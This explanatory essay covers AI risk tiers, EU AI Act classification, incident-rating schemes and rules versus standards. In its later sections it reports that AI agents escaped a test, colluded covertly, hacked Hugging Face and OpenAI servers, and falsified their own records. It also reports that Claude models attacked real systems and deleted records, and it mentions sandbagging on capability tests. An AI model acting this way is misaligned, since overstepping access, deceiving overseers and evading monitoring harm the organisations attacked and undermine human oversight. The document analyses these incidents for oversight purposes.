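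**Deployment context** is what the system is for and where it runs. An operator would decide whether the setting is high-stakes, such as the military or critical infrastructure, and whether a failure could spread to other systems. **Affordances** are the resources and opportunities that let the system affect the world, such as a connection to a bank. **Permissions** are what the system is allowed to do with them.

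The payments agent's bank connection is an affordance, and its right to send up to $100 without approval is a permission. The operator would ask whether the agent needs the connection, consider everything the agent could do with it, and give the agent the fewest permissions that let it do its job. None of this requires a capability test, so a model can't undermine it by deliberately doing badly on one.

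Stix and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this approach. A very capable system might persuade users to give it more access, so how strict the limits need to be still depends on capability. They also expect businesses and governments to face growing pressure to give AI systems more power in more important settings. A developer can refuse to grant permissions in its own products, but it often has little say over what customers connect to its model, and almost none once it has published the model's weights. Limits on access therefore suit the organisation that runs a system better than they suit a developer deciding whether to release one.

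### How biosafety levels became more flexible

Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels loosely on biosafety levels, the four grades of containment in laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. Experts also sort the microbes themselves into four risk groups, but a Risk Group 3 microbe doesn't always belong in a Biosafety Level 3 laboratory.

The third edition of WHO's *Laboratory Biosafety Manual* (2004) listed risk groups alongside biosafety levels in a table, but it also told laboratories to assess the risk of their work. The groups varied between countries because WHO advised each country to draw up its own list, taking account of local immunity and whether vaccines and treatments were available.

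The fourth edition (2020) loosened the link between a microbe's risk group and the laboratory level. WHO explained that the risk also depends on the procedure and the staff's competence, but people had come to believe that the risk group directly determined the level. Laboratories now start with core requirements and add "heightened control measures" if a risk assessment shows they are needed, and only the most dangerous work needs maximum containment.

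For example, WHO's guidance on Covid-19 allowed laboratories to run standard diagnostic tests on patients' samples with precautions equivalent to Biosafety Level 2, but required Level 3 for growing the virus. The virus was the same in both cases, but growing it produces far more of it.

Anthropic has moved in much the same direction. Its safety levels originally described both models and safeguards, but in 2024 it restricted the term to safeguards. In 2026, it stopped listing the controls that future levels would require because it found such lists "overly rigid". The comparison with laboratories also supports giving Fable and Mythos different safeguards, since a laboratory might use different safeguards for two procedures with the same virus.

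The analogy is weaker for the people involved. A scientist's skill usually makes laboratory work safer, but an AI model is more dangerous in the hands of a skilled user who wants to cause harm, so vetting users for competence alone would be a mistake. A laboratory can also assess a procedure before anyone starts it, whereas a developer can't assess millions of conversations one by one and has to sort its users into a few broad classes. Laboratories can check their judgements against decades of recorded infections, while AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes.

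Flexible rules also need someone trustworthy to apply them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, normally decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The policy guarantees an outside review only in limited cases, mainly when a model has passed the threshold for automating AI research or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one.

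## Do legal risk tiers follow the AI system or its use?

AI companies choose their own capability thresholds, but the EU's AI Act sets risk classes in law. It classifies AI systems mainly by their use, and general-purpose models mainly by how much computation was used to train them. A system is a finished product, such as a hiring tool, and may contain a general-purpose model. Under the Act, a system's provider is the company that puts it on the market, and a deployer is an organisation that uses it.

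The Act bans a few uses. In the next tier down, providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their training data, keep records and make human oversight possible. Providers of most other systems have light duties or none.

### The high-risk list

A system can be high-risk in two ways. The first is to be a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device or a lift, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an outside safety assessment before sale.

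The second way is to appear in Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas, including employment, education and border control. The entries are quite specific. The amended text in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* includes software that judges whether people are creditworthy, but not software that detects financial fraud.

Article 6(3) exempts some systems whose use is on the list. A provider can work through it in three steps:

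1. Does the system profile people, for example by automatically evaluating their performance at work? If so, it is always high-risk.
2. If not, does it do one of four limited jobs? These are a narrow procedural task, improving the result of work that a person has finished, spotting departures from past decision patterns without replacing human review, and preparing for an assessment.
3. If it does, the system isn't high-risk, but the provider has to document its reasoning before sale and register the system in an EU database.

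Software that converts CVs into a standard format would probably be exempt, but software that ranks applicants by their likely performance would not be, because it profiles them.

The exemption is meant for systems that pose no significant risk, including those that don't materially influence decisions, but all four conditions depend on what the system is "intended" to do rather than what happens in practice. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* also starts from the purpose the provider specifies. Suppose a tool summarises job applications to help a recruiter prepare, but the recruiter has 200 to get through in an afternoon and never opens the originals. The tool then strongly influences who gets an interview, although its stated purpose hasn't changed.

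Outsiders will also find it harder to spot such cases. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, shortened the registration form for exempt systems. Providers no longer have to summarise in the database why they think a system isn't high-risk, though authorities can still ask for the full assessment.

### The computation threshold

The Act puts some general-purpose models in a class called "systemic risk". Developers of models in this class must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and protect them from theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in the class if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

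A common rule of thumb estimates training compute by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and then by six. By this estimate, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is under the threshold. Training the same model on 20 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10^25, which is over it. Developers can also estimate the figure from the hardware they used. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a report for the Commission, discusses both methods and warns that complex model designs make the estimate harder.

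A provider has two weeks to notify the EU's AI Office after its model crosses the threshold, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. It can then argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. That argument has to be based on the model's capabilities, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), so having few customers presumably wouldn't be enough.

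The Commission can also add a model that falls below the threshold to the class, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The number of users is one of the criteria for these decisions. A provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

The threshold dates from 2023 and looks outdated. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed it within months. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, but the article reported that it hadn't committed to doing so.

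There are reasons to move the threshold in either direction. Developers use more computation every year, so a threshold of 10^25 covers more and more models that are well behind the best. But training methods also improve, so a model just under the threshold today can do more than one just under it in 2023. If efficiency tripled every year, it would improve 16-fold in two and a half years, and the threshold would have to fall to about 6 × 10^23 to mark the same level of ability.

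The Act's own definition supports raising the threshold. The class covers models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so a model can stop meeting the definition when its rivals improve, even if it is as dangerous as before. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to spare local companies. A higher threshold would let the AI Office concentrate on the newest models, but it would be a mistake to treat last year's models as safe just because more capable ones exist.

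Training computation also doesn't account for better scaffolds and larger computing budgets after training, which can raise a model's scores considerably. It doesn't reflect how many people use the model either. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes a proposal by the Commission's Joint Research Centre to count users as a key indicator of systemic risk. That would give use more weight in a class where it now counts for little.

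### One model in two uses

The two methods work independently, so a product can fall under both, either or neither. Take the two versions of the 100-billion-parameter model above, and suppose that one company builds a payments agent on it and another builds a tool that ranks job applicants:

| Training computation | Payments agent | Applicant-ranking tool |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10^24 | Neither class | High-risk system |
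| 1.2 × 10^25 | Systemic-risk model | Systemic-risk model in a high-risk system |

The additional training changes the duties of the model's developer, whatever its customers build, and the use changes those of the company that sells the product.

The payments agent isn't high-risk in either row because nothing in Annex III covers software that spends a company's money. Under OWASP's AIVSS, a flaw in this agent would score much higher than the same flaw in a help-desk chatbot. The difference is defensible, since the Act is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and a company that loses its own money has good reasons to protect itself. But a security team can learn very little from a system being "not high-risk" under the Act.

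### How a system changes class

The Commission can add a use to Annex III if it falls within one of the eight existing areas and is at least as risky as the uses already there. It has to consider, among other things, how widely people use such systems, whether they have already caused harm, how vulnerable the affected people are and whether the harm is reversible. It can remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk, as long as removing it doesn't reduce overall protection. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, each have three months to object to a change, or six if they ask for an extension.

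These powers favour caution. The Commission may add new grounds for exemption if it has concrete evidence that some listed systems are harmless, but it must delete an existing ground if the evidence shows this is needed to maintain protection. It can't add a ninth area, though, so covering something like the payments agent would probably take a new law.

A system's risk class can also change without any change to the rules. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, notes that a company takes on a provider's duties if it rebrands or substantially modifies another company's high-risk system, or if it puts a system not classed as high-risk to a high-risk use. For example, an employer that sets up a general chatbot to rank applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system.

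The chatbot's original provider then has to supply documentation, explain known limitations and give the employer technical access. But the provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. Most suppliers will presumably add this restriction to their terms. The employer would then have all the duties but little of the information it needs to carry them out.

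As a rough guide, the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a company that retrains somebody else's general-purpose model as the provider of a new one only if the retraining takes more than a third of the original computation. Fine-tuning usually takes far less than that, but Shanghai AI Lab found that it can still make a model much less honest.

### When the high-risk duties begin

The Omnibus postponed the duties for uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

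Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, and the exemption covers new copies of the same model. Systems for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. A provider that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it for years without meeting the requirements. The tool could spread from ten employers to 10,000 and remain exempt, because wider use is not a design change. Providers may also put off a useful redesign because it would end the exemption.

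### The ban on "nudification" apps

Lawmakers can move a use between classes by passing a new law, as they did with apps that make realistic nude images of real people without their consent. Before the Omnibus, the Act mainly required people to label such images as artificial. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned the apps, along with systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The use moved from near the bottom of the scale to the top without ever being on the high-risk list.

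The change was fast for EU legislation. According to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026), lawmakers agreed on the ban in May, after outrage early in the year over images people had made with the chatbot Grok. They could move quickly partly because the Omnibus was already going through the legislative process. ComplexDiscovery's *EU Rewrites the AI Act's Clock and Bans Nudification Tools* dates the original Omnibus proposal to November 2025.

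Even this ban depends on context. A provider may not sell a system intended to make such images. It also may not sell a general image editor that lacks reasonable safeguards if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it without significant technical changes. Removing a filter could therefore turn a lawful product into a prohibited one without any change to the model.

Under the Omnibus, the adequacy of safeguards depends partly on the state of the art, so protections that are adequate now could become inadequate as better ones appear. The rule for deployers is narrower. It covers only people who use a system to make the banned material, so a photographer can legally retouch landscapes with an editor even if its provider can't legally sell it.

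Providers have to apply these tests before they know exactly how regulators will interpret them. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply* lists maximum fines of €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, but the guidelines on the ban are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027. A day after the ban began, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU. One day is too short to judge enforcement, but a new legal class doesn't remove the hazard by itself.

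### Can companies classify their own systems?

In 2023, the German institute appliedAI tried to classify 106 business AI systems under drafts of the Act. It found that 18% were high-risk and 42% were not, and it couldn't tell for the other 40%. The share of high-risk systems in the sample could therefore have been anywhere from 18% to 58%, compared with the Commission's earlier estimate of 5–15% for AI systems in general. The sample wasn't representative, and the study predates the final text of the Article 6(3) exemption, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. But specialists did the classifying, and an ordinary company would probably have been unsure more often.

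Lawmakers have since acknowledged in the Omnibus that part of the problem was the Act's definition of a "safety component", which was too unclear for providers to tell whether their systems qualified. The new definition excludes systems used solely for purposes such as convenience or efficiency, unless a failure would endanger health or safety. Software that saves electricity by adjusting a lift's speed would still count as a safety component if a fault could injure a passenger, whatever purpose its provider had stated.

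The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines on high-risk classification, with practical examples, by 2 February 2026, but they were still a draft in July, according to Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. Companies argue that the distinctions for general-purpose models are hard to interpret, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. They have an interest in lighter rules, but the legal scholar Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, similarly considers "systemic risk" a flexible but uncertain legal category.

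### Should the law grade scenarios instead?

The legal researcher Claudio Novelli and colleagues argued in 2024 that risk can be misjudged under the Act because its risk classes are based on broad fields of application. They proposed grading specific scenarios, using a method from climate research. An assessor would consider the hazard, who is exposed to it, how vulnerable those people are, what measures are in place to limit the harm, and how these factors affect one another.

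If risk is graded by scenario, an applicant-ranking tool might get a lower grade at a café that hires two people a year and interviews every applicant than at an agency that screens most of a city's warehouse workers. The Act puts both uses in the same class, so grading by scenario comes closer to measuring risk.

The usual reply is that companies need to know their duties in advance. A provider has to choose training data and build in record-keeping while developing the tool, before it knows who will buy it. If it later sells the tool to 500 employers, it could have 500 grades, one for each employer, and some would change as the employers grew. Someone would also have a reason to make each scenario sound less risky than it is.

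Lawmakers valued predictability highly when they postponed the high-risk duties. The Commission had wanted the start date to depend on whether technical standards and other support were ready. Parliament and the Council both rejected this and chose fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

The Act does require some assessment of scenarios within a class. Before using certain high-risk systems, some deployers will have to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights and update the assessment if relevant facts change. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that this duty starts on 2 December 2027 and that the Commission is consulting on a template. The duty probably wouldn't cover the café or the agency, because it mostly applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and lenders and insurers.

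### Tiers in the EU code of practice

Developers of systemic-risk models can use a voluntary code to show that they comply with the Act. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires signatories to define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, based on the model's capabilities. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that setting the tiers in advance stops a company from adjusting its risk tolerance just before a release. But each company decides how much risk is acceptable, so two signatories could test the same model and reach different decisions about releasing it.

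The chapter covers models rather than finished systems, but signatories have to consider the software a model may be built into and the computing power available to it. They also have to update their report on a model if they have reason to think that their case for its safety no longer holds. Possible reasons include further training, new tools, a material change in how people use the model, a serious incident and better testing methods. If a signatory plans the change itself, it has to finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

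This covers new tools for existing models, which Anthropic's own triggers could miss. The code also requires signatories to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as for models that haven't changed.

Signatories also have to forecast when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* describes talks in 2026 about using more structured methods and combining forecasts across the industry. Combined forecasts could give regulators some warning, but companies that define their tiers differently would be forecasting different things.

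The provider usually decides whether a change is large enough to matter, and regulators may not hear about the changes it dismisses. Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell complain that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, including how much computation a company used and how its models scored.

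## How are AI incidents rated and re-rated?

Rating an AI incident can be hard even though it has already happened, because first reports are often incomplete and raters have to choose between realised harm (what actually happened) and potential harm (what could easily have happened). If a payments agent tries to send $50,000 to a thief and a bank clerk stops the transfer, the realised harm is close to zero, but the potential harm is a $50,000 loss.

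### What the incident databases record

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public archive of cases in which AI systems reportedly caused harm or nearly did. Its editors work from news stories, court filings and other public documents. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells them to record allegations without trying to settle whether they are true. A record names the system, its developer, its user and whoever it harmed, but has no field for severity. For a case to be included, the harm only has to be worse than ordinary inconvenience.

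Near misses count if something outside the system prevented the harm. It is a near miss if a worker cuts the power to a robot that is moving dangerously, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down. The rule makes sense for an archive of harm, but it leaves out cases where a model behaved dangerously and a built-in safeguard barely prevented harm.

When new facts emerge, editors add later reports to the existing record. Notes on later developments are optional, so readers can't always tell how understanding of an event changed.

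CSET, the Georgetown research centre, added its own classification to nearly 300 of these incidents between June 2022 and June 2024, then stopped. The "harm levels" in CSET's *Adding Structure to AI Harm* describe how close an event came to causing harm, so they are not severity scores. CSET left the severity and extent of harm for future versions.

It can be hard to tell from public reports even whether harm occurred. In an early version of the classification, the AI Incident Database lists 41 incidents as having caused harm, 15 as near misses and 44 as unclear.

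### How well do raters agree?

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to read reports from the AI Incident Database (AIID) and rate the severity of each incident, from Negligible to Catastrophic, on 13 types of harm, such as physical injury and financial loss. An incident with no reported harm of a given type gets a Negligible rating for that type, so a near miss would presumably get Negligible on all 13.

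MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a test of the ratings in which two experts independently classified ten incidents, using the ten types of harm then on the scale. Their agreement on severity, measured by kappa, was only 0.31. This version of kappa penalises large disagreements more, so a disagreement between 1 and 4 counts nine times as much as one between 1 and 2. The experts agreed more on the EU AI Act's risk classes (0.56), although ten incidents are too few to draw firm conclusions from the difference.

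Several models matched or beat 0.31 on severity, but the comparison favours them. MIT compared each model with a consensus the experts reached after discussion, but compared the experts only with each other, using their ratings from before the discussion. Each expert would probably have agreed more with the consensus, because they helped write it. MIT also revised the instructions for the EU risk classes and reported an improvement on the same ten incidents it had used to revise them. It plans to hold back some incidents for later tests.

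MIT now plans to reclassify the whole database with a better model and new instructions. This should keep old and new incidents comparable, unlike rating only the new ones. But many scores could change without any new facts about the incidents, so researchers who use the scores need to record the version as well as the date.

### Which incidents do companies have to report?

The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) classifies events that have caused harm as incidents, serious incidents or disasters, and events that could plausibly cause harm as hazards or serious hazards. The OECD also runs a monitor that uses news articles to label events automatically.

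Under the EU's AI Act, a "serious incident" must lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers of high-risk systems and developers of systemic-risk models have separate duties to report such incidents. The European Commission's draft guidance for high-risk systems (2025) aims to follow the OECD's framework where possible, but the Act's definition covers only realised harm, and the Act has no equivalent of the OECD's hazards.

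Signatories to the EU's code of practice have five days to report cybersecurity breaches and 15 to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. TNW notes that no deadline clearly applies when a model behaves in ways nobody intended but causes no measurable harm. The duties begin only when a developer puts a model on the market, so they may not cover models that a company uses internally.

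California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that three of the law's four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage.

The fourth category can cover a near miss, but only if the model meets three conditions. It must use deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, do so outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and do so in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena object that a company may need to investigate whether these conditions hold before it reports, even though reports are meant to prompt investigations.

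| Scheme | Who decides | Evidence | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Editors | Public reports | Included if something outside the system prevented harm |
| CSET | Annotators | AIID reports | A separate category |
| MIT | A language model | AIID reports | Probably rated Negligible |
| OECD monitor | Automated labelling | News articles | Can count as hazards |
| EU AI Act | The company first | Its own records | Not serious incidents |
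| SB 53 | The company first | Its own records | Only in the fourth category |

AI companies have the best evidence about an incident, but they also have a stake in how it is rated. Incident databases are more independent but rely on published information.

### Ranking harms without severity scores

Since raters disagree so much about severity, a method that needs only an order from least to most severe would help. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) proposes one for deciding which categories of harm deserve attention first. It uses 816 expert annotations of the kind of harm and the group affected in incidents from AIAAIC, another public repository.

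The method has three steps:

1. For each category of harm, calculate the share of annotations that name each affected group.
2. Rank the groups by how severe harm to them is. The paper's example has nine groups, from artists and content creators (1) to the general public (9).
3. Plot a curve, adding the groups in rank order. The horizontal axis shows the cumulative share of annotations and the vertical axis shows the rank divided by nine. The area under the curve is the category's score, called AIH.

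If straight lines join the points, the area simplifies to:

AIH = (average rank − 0.5) ÷ number of groups

Political and economic harm scored highest, at 0.85 (an average rank of about 8.2). Physical harm scored 0.73, and financial and business harm scored lowest, at 0.51 (an average rank of about 5.1).

Vei and colleagues say that AIH measures how concentrated harm is among the most severely affected groups, but AIH is an average, and an average can't show concentration. The score is 0.5 whether all the harm in a category falls on the group ranked fifth or is spread equally across all nine groups. Averaging ranks also treats each step between groups as equally large, which is the kind of assumption the method was meant to avoid.

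The example also ranks people instead of injuries. A worker's death would count as rank 5, while a misleading advert seen by the general public would count as rank 9. Vei and colleagues call their order illustrative and let users choose another. They also say the method can rank incidents directly, which would avoid this problem.

The order of the groups strongly affects the scores. Vei and colleagues found that swapping up to five random pairs of neighbouring groups hardly changed the ranking of harms, but these swaps only change the order slightly. Across all possible orders, the score for political harm ranges from 0.13 to 0.86, so its score of 0.85 in the example order is close to the maximum. Reversing that order would lower the score to 0.15 and move political harm from first place to last.

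AIH is therefore easy to recalculate when annotations change, but it can't settle a disagreement about severity. People who disagree about scores may well disagree about the order too.

### How the nuclear scale handles early ratings

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) helped to create, runs from 1 to 7. Each level is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. National authorities assign the ratings and can issue a provisional rating before they know all the facts.

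Japan's regulator re-rated the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear accident twice after the earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011 damaged the plant. It rated the accident at level 4 on 12 March, level 5 on 18 March and level 7 on 12 April. The rating rose by the equivalent of a thousandfold increase in severity in a month. Most of the radioactive material had escaped in March, so the final change mainly reflected better estimates of the release.

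The scale can also grade events that release no radioactive material, based on how many layers of protection failed. These events can reach level 3, which includes a near accident at a power plant with no safety provisions left. A 1989 fire at Spain's Vandellòs plant was rated level 3. Under the AIID's rule, an equally narrow escape might not even count as a near miss if the last safeguard to hold was part of the system.

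Each time officials raise a provisional rating, the public may take it as a sign that they were hiding something. But the alternatives were to give no rating for a month or to leave the accident at level 4. Nuclear regulators can estimate the amount of radioactive material released, while AI incidents have no comparable physical quantity.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, reported that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into its servers. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said the system had accessed a limited set of internal data and several credentials. The company had found no tampering with public models and didn't know which model was behind the attack. By 20 July, the OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026) had labelled the event an "AI incident" that harmed property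 and reputation.

The next day, OpenAI (2026) said its own models were responsible. They had escaped from a cybersecurity test and were looking for its answers. The damage was unchanged, but this news made the event more worrying because it meant nobody had directed the attack.

Two investigations published on 26 August added much more detail. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

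The agents had also looked for ways to falsify records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts METR checked contained some successful falsification, all of it small in scale. The exact percentage is less certain than the finding that falsification occurred, because METR's investigators relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to analyse over a thousand very long transcripts.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also reported more actual harm. Agents had gained full control of one Hugging Face server and later of a research cluster at OpenAI, but had not affected OpenAI's customer data. METR's investigation didn't cover the break-in at OpenAI, so the public account of it comes from OpenAI.

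In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The falsified records make SB 53's deception condition much easier to meet, but it is still debatable whether the agents demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

At a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. METR published its findings 16 days later. The office may well have reached the same conclusion afterwards, but a provisional rating would at least have given it a reason to reconsider.

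OpenAI published its findings anyway. It now wants California to strengthen the law, according to TNW's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI and Anthropic also briefed the European Commission before disclosing their incidents publicly (Foo, 2026). Voluntary disclosure worked fairly well here, but it depends on companies being willing to publish embarrassing facts.

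### The four Anthropic incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) described three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

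Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target, and Anthropic considered the impact of this incident the most serious. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model broke into another company but stopped when it identified the target as real. Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

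Anthropic revised that judgement on 9 September. It had found a fourth incident, from January, and now said the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It also said it had relied too heavily on the models' statements about what they believed.

Anthropic got part of its evidence by rerunning the models from points in the original transcripts, sometimes with altered facts. Mythos 5 still attacked when Anthropic made it clearer that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal model had stopped by itself in the original incident in July, but it kept attacking in most of the reruns, so its good behaviour in July may have been luck.

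Unlike nuclear regulators, AI developers can approximately replay an incident to see how often it would have ended differently, and so estimate its potential harm. These reruns are imperfect because the model may detect that the situation is artificial, but they provide better evidence than a single outcome.

The new analysis also changed which incident looked worst. The Opus 4.7 case had probably still caused the most actual harm, and Anthropic now said that the model had deleted records as well as taking data. But Anthropic was most concerned about Mythos 5, because of how it had behaved when the evidence pointed to a real target.

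### Ratings before and after investigation

Neither company used the OECD's categories, but they can be applied to what each had reported at the time:

| | First report | After investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, realised harm | Incident | Incident, arguably serious |
| Hugging Face, potential harm | Hazard of unclear severity | Serious hazard |
| Anthropic, realised harm | Incident | Incident |
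| Anthropic, potential harm | Hazard, mainly from a faulty test setup | Serious hazard without the usual safeguards |

The last entry depends on which deployment the rater considers. Anthropic had turned off its cyber safeguards for the tests, and says the filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. A rating for ordinary customers should therefore be lower than one for the company's own testing. However, one type of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it would have accepted the model's reasoning that the systems were simulated.

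Fukushima's rating rose because officials learned that more harm had occurred. In the AI cases, investigators learned somewhat more about the damage and much more about what the models would do, so a rating based only on realised harm would have changed little between July and September.

Such a scale would also have missed the early signs at OpenAI. Agents left their first message for one another on 12 May, and an internal team noticed message-board activity and unauthorised internet access later that month. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know how significant the earlier activity was. A near-miss rating might have brought it to their attention before the attack on Hugging Face. But it might also have been one of many alerts that month, and OpenAI hasn't said how many others turned out to be harmless.

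## When should a rating stay fixed, and when should it be recomputed?

The Hugging Face and Anthropic incidents looked different after investigation, but the investigations took weeks, and much of the evidence came from the companies responsible. Recomputing a rating takes work and gives anyone who would gain from a lower rating another chance to argue for one. A fixed label avoids most of that work and leaves fewer chances to argue.

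### The case for fixed labels

Fixed labels make comparison easy, because two companies discussing a CVSS 9.8 flaw are using the same number for it. Wunder and colleagues found that 85% of survey respondents consider CVSS inconsistent, yet 80% still find it useful, so a shared number seems to have some value even when scoring is inconsistent. The best counterargument is that a shared number can be wrong for most of the people who use it. A contextual scheme could keep much of the benefit by also publishing each finding's rating in one or two reference deployments, such as a chatbot without tools and an agent that can send email.

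Labels also provide a rating quickly. A security team can look one up on the day a flaw becomes public, and a developer can assign one before anybody has deployed the model. Only the first rating has to be this quick, so a team can start with the label and replace it wherever it gets better information.

The argument from cost is stronger. *Rules versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares rules, whose content is set in advance, with standards, whose content is decided only when somebody applies them. A speed limit is a rule, and a duty to drive carefully is a standard. Rules usually cost more to write, and standards cost more to apply. Suppose experts spend $5,000 agreeing on a fixed label, which then costs each user $1 to look up, while a contextual rating costs $500 to prepare and $10 for each user to apply. The label is cheaper overall once more than 500 people use it, and a popular product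 can have millions of users. But this comparison leaves out what users lose by acting on a wrong label. If a patch takes a day to install, spending ten minutes to find out whether it can wait is worthwhile.

An auditor can check a fixed label against a public list, whereas a contextual rating depends on facts that may have changed since the assessment. Companies can also learn their duties in advance from fixed labels. Kaplow argues that people are more likely to behave as a law intends if they can easily find out what it requires before they act.

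Kaplow also offers the best reply to both points, by separating when a law gets its content from how detailed it is. A rule can be set in advance and still take account of many facts. For example, CISA's table of patch deadlines is the same for every agency, but the deadline depends on whether outsiders can reach the machine. An agency can work out its deadline beforehand, and an auditor can check the answer. A rating can therefore depend on context without leaving much to discretion.

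Waiting can also help a regulator. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) describes a regulator that doesn't know what compliance will cost each company. Companies' early choices reveal something about those costs, so a regulator that waits can set better requirements, but companies that guessed wrong then have to pay to adjust. Waiting therefore makes more sense for a filter that a developer can change in a day than for training data that it would have to collect again. However, a large company can choose its early behaviour to influence the requirement, which it can't do once the rule exists. This is a serious problem in AI because a handful of companies build the most capable models.

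### What happened when banks rated their own loans

Banking has much better evidence than AI on how people behave when they benefit from the low ratings they give. Regulators make banks fund part of their lending with shareholders' money (capital) so that they can absorb losses. Older rules sorted loans into broad categories, each with a flat capital requirement. The Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, let banks with approved models make their own estimates of each borrower's chance of default. A lower estimate meant the bank needed less capital.

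*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) tests whether banks took advantage of this. Banks moved to the new system one group of loans at a time, as supervisors approved each model, so a firm could have loans from two banks when only one bank's estimate affected how much capital that bank needed. Both banks estimated the chance that the firm would default within a year. For the same firm in the same year, the estimates were 22–29% lower when they affected capital. This reduced the capital required for a typical borrower by 12.5–17.5%.

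The banks seem to have known that these loans were riskier than their estimates implied, because they charged similar or higher interest on them. Actual losses were also similar or higher. The underestimates were largest where banks had the most to gain, for example at banks short of capital. Behn and colleagues calculate that banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76%, if the rules had used actual default rates.

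The problem was worse for loans issued after the reform. Estimates for existing borrowers didn't change significantly when their loans moved to the new system, so the banks don't appear to have simply lowered the numbers they already had. An auditor looking for altered ratings would probably have missed most of the problem.

Fixed labels create bad incentives too. Under a flat capital charge, a bank needs as much capital for a safe loan as for a risky one in the same category, so it has a reason to prefer the risky loan, which usually pays more interest. Similarly, if a label ignores deployment, a company doesn't get a lower rating for making its payments agent ask for approval. Vendors can also press for a lower fixed label, but they have fewer chances to do so than with a recomputed rating, and everybody can see the result.

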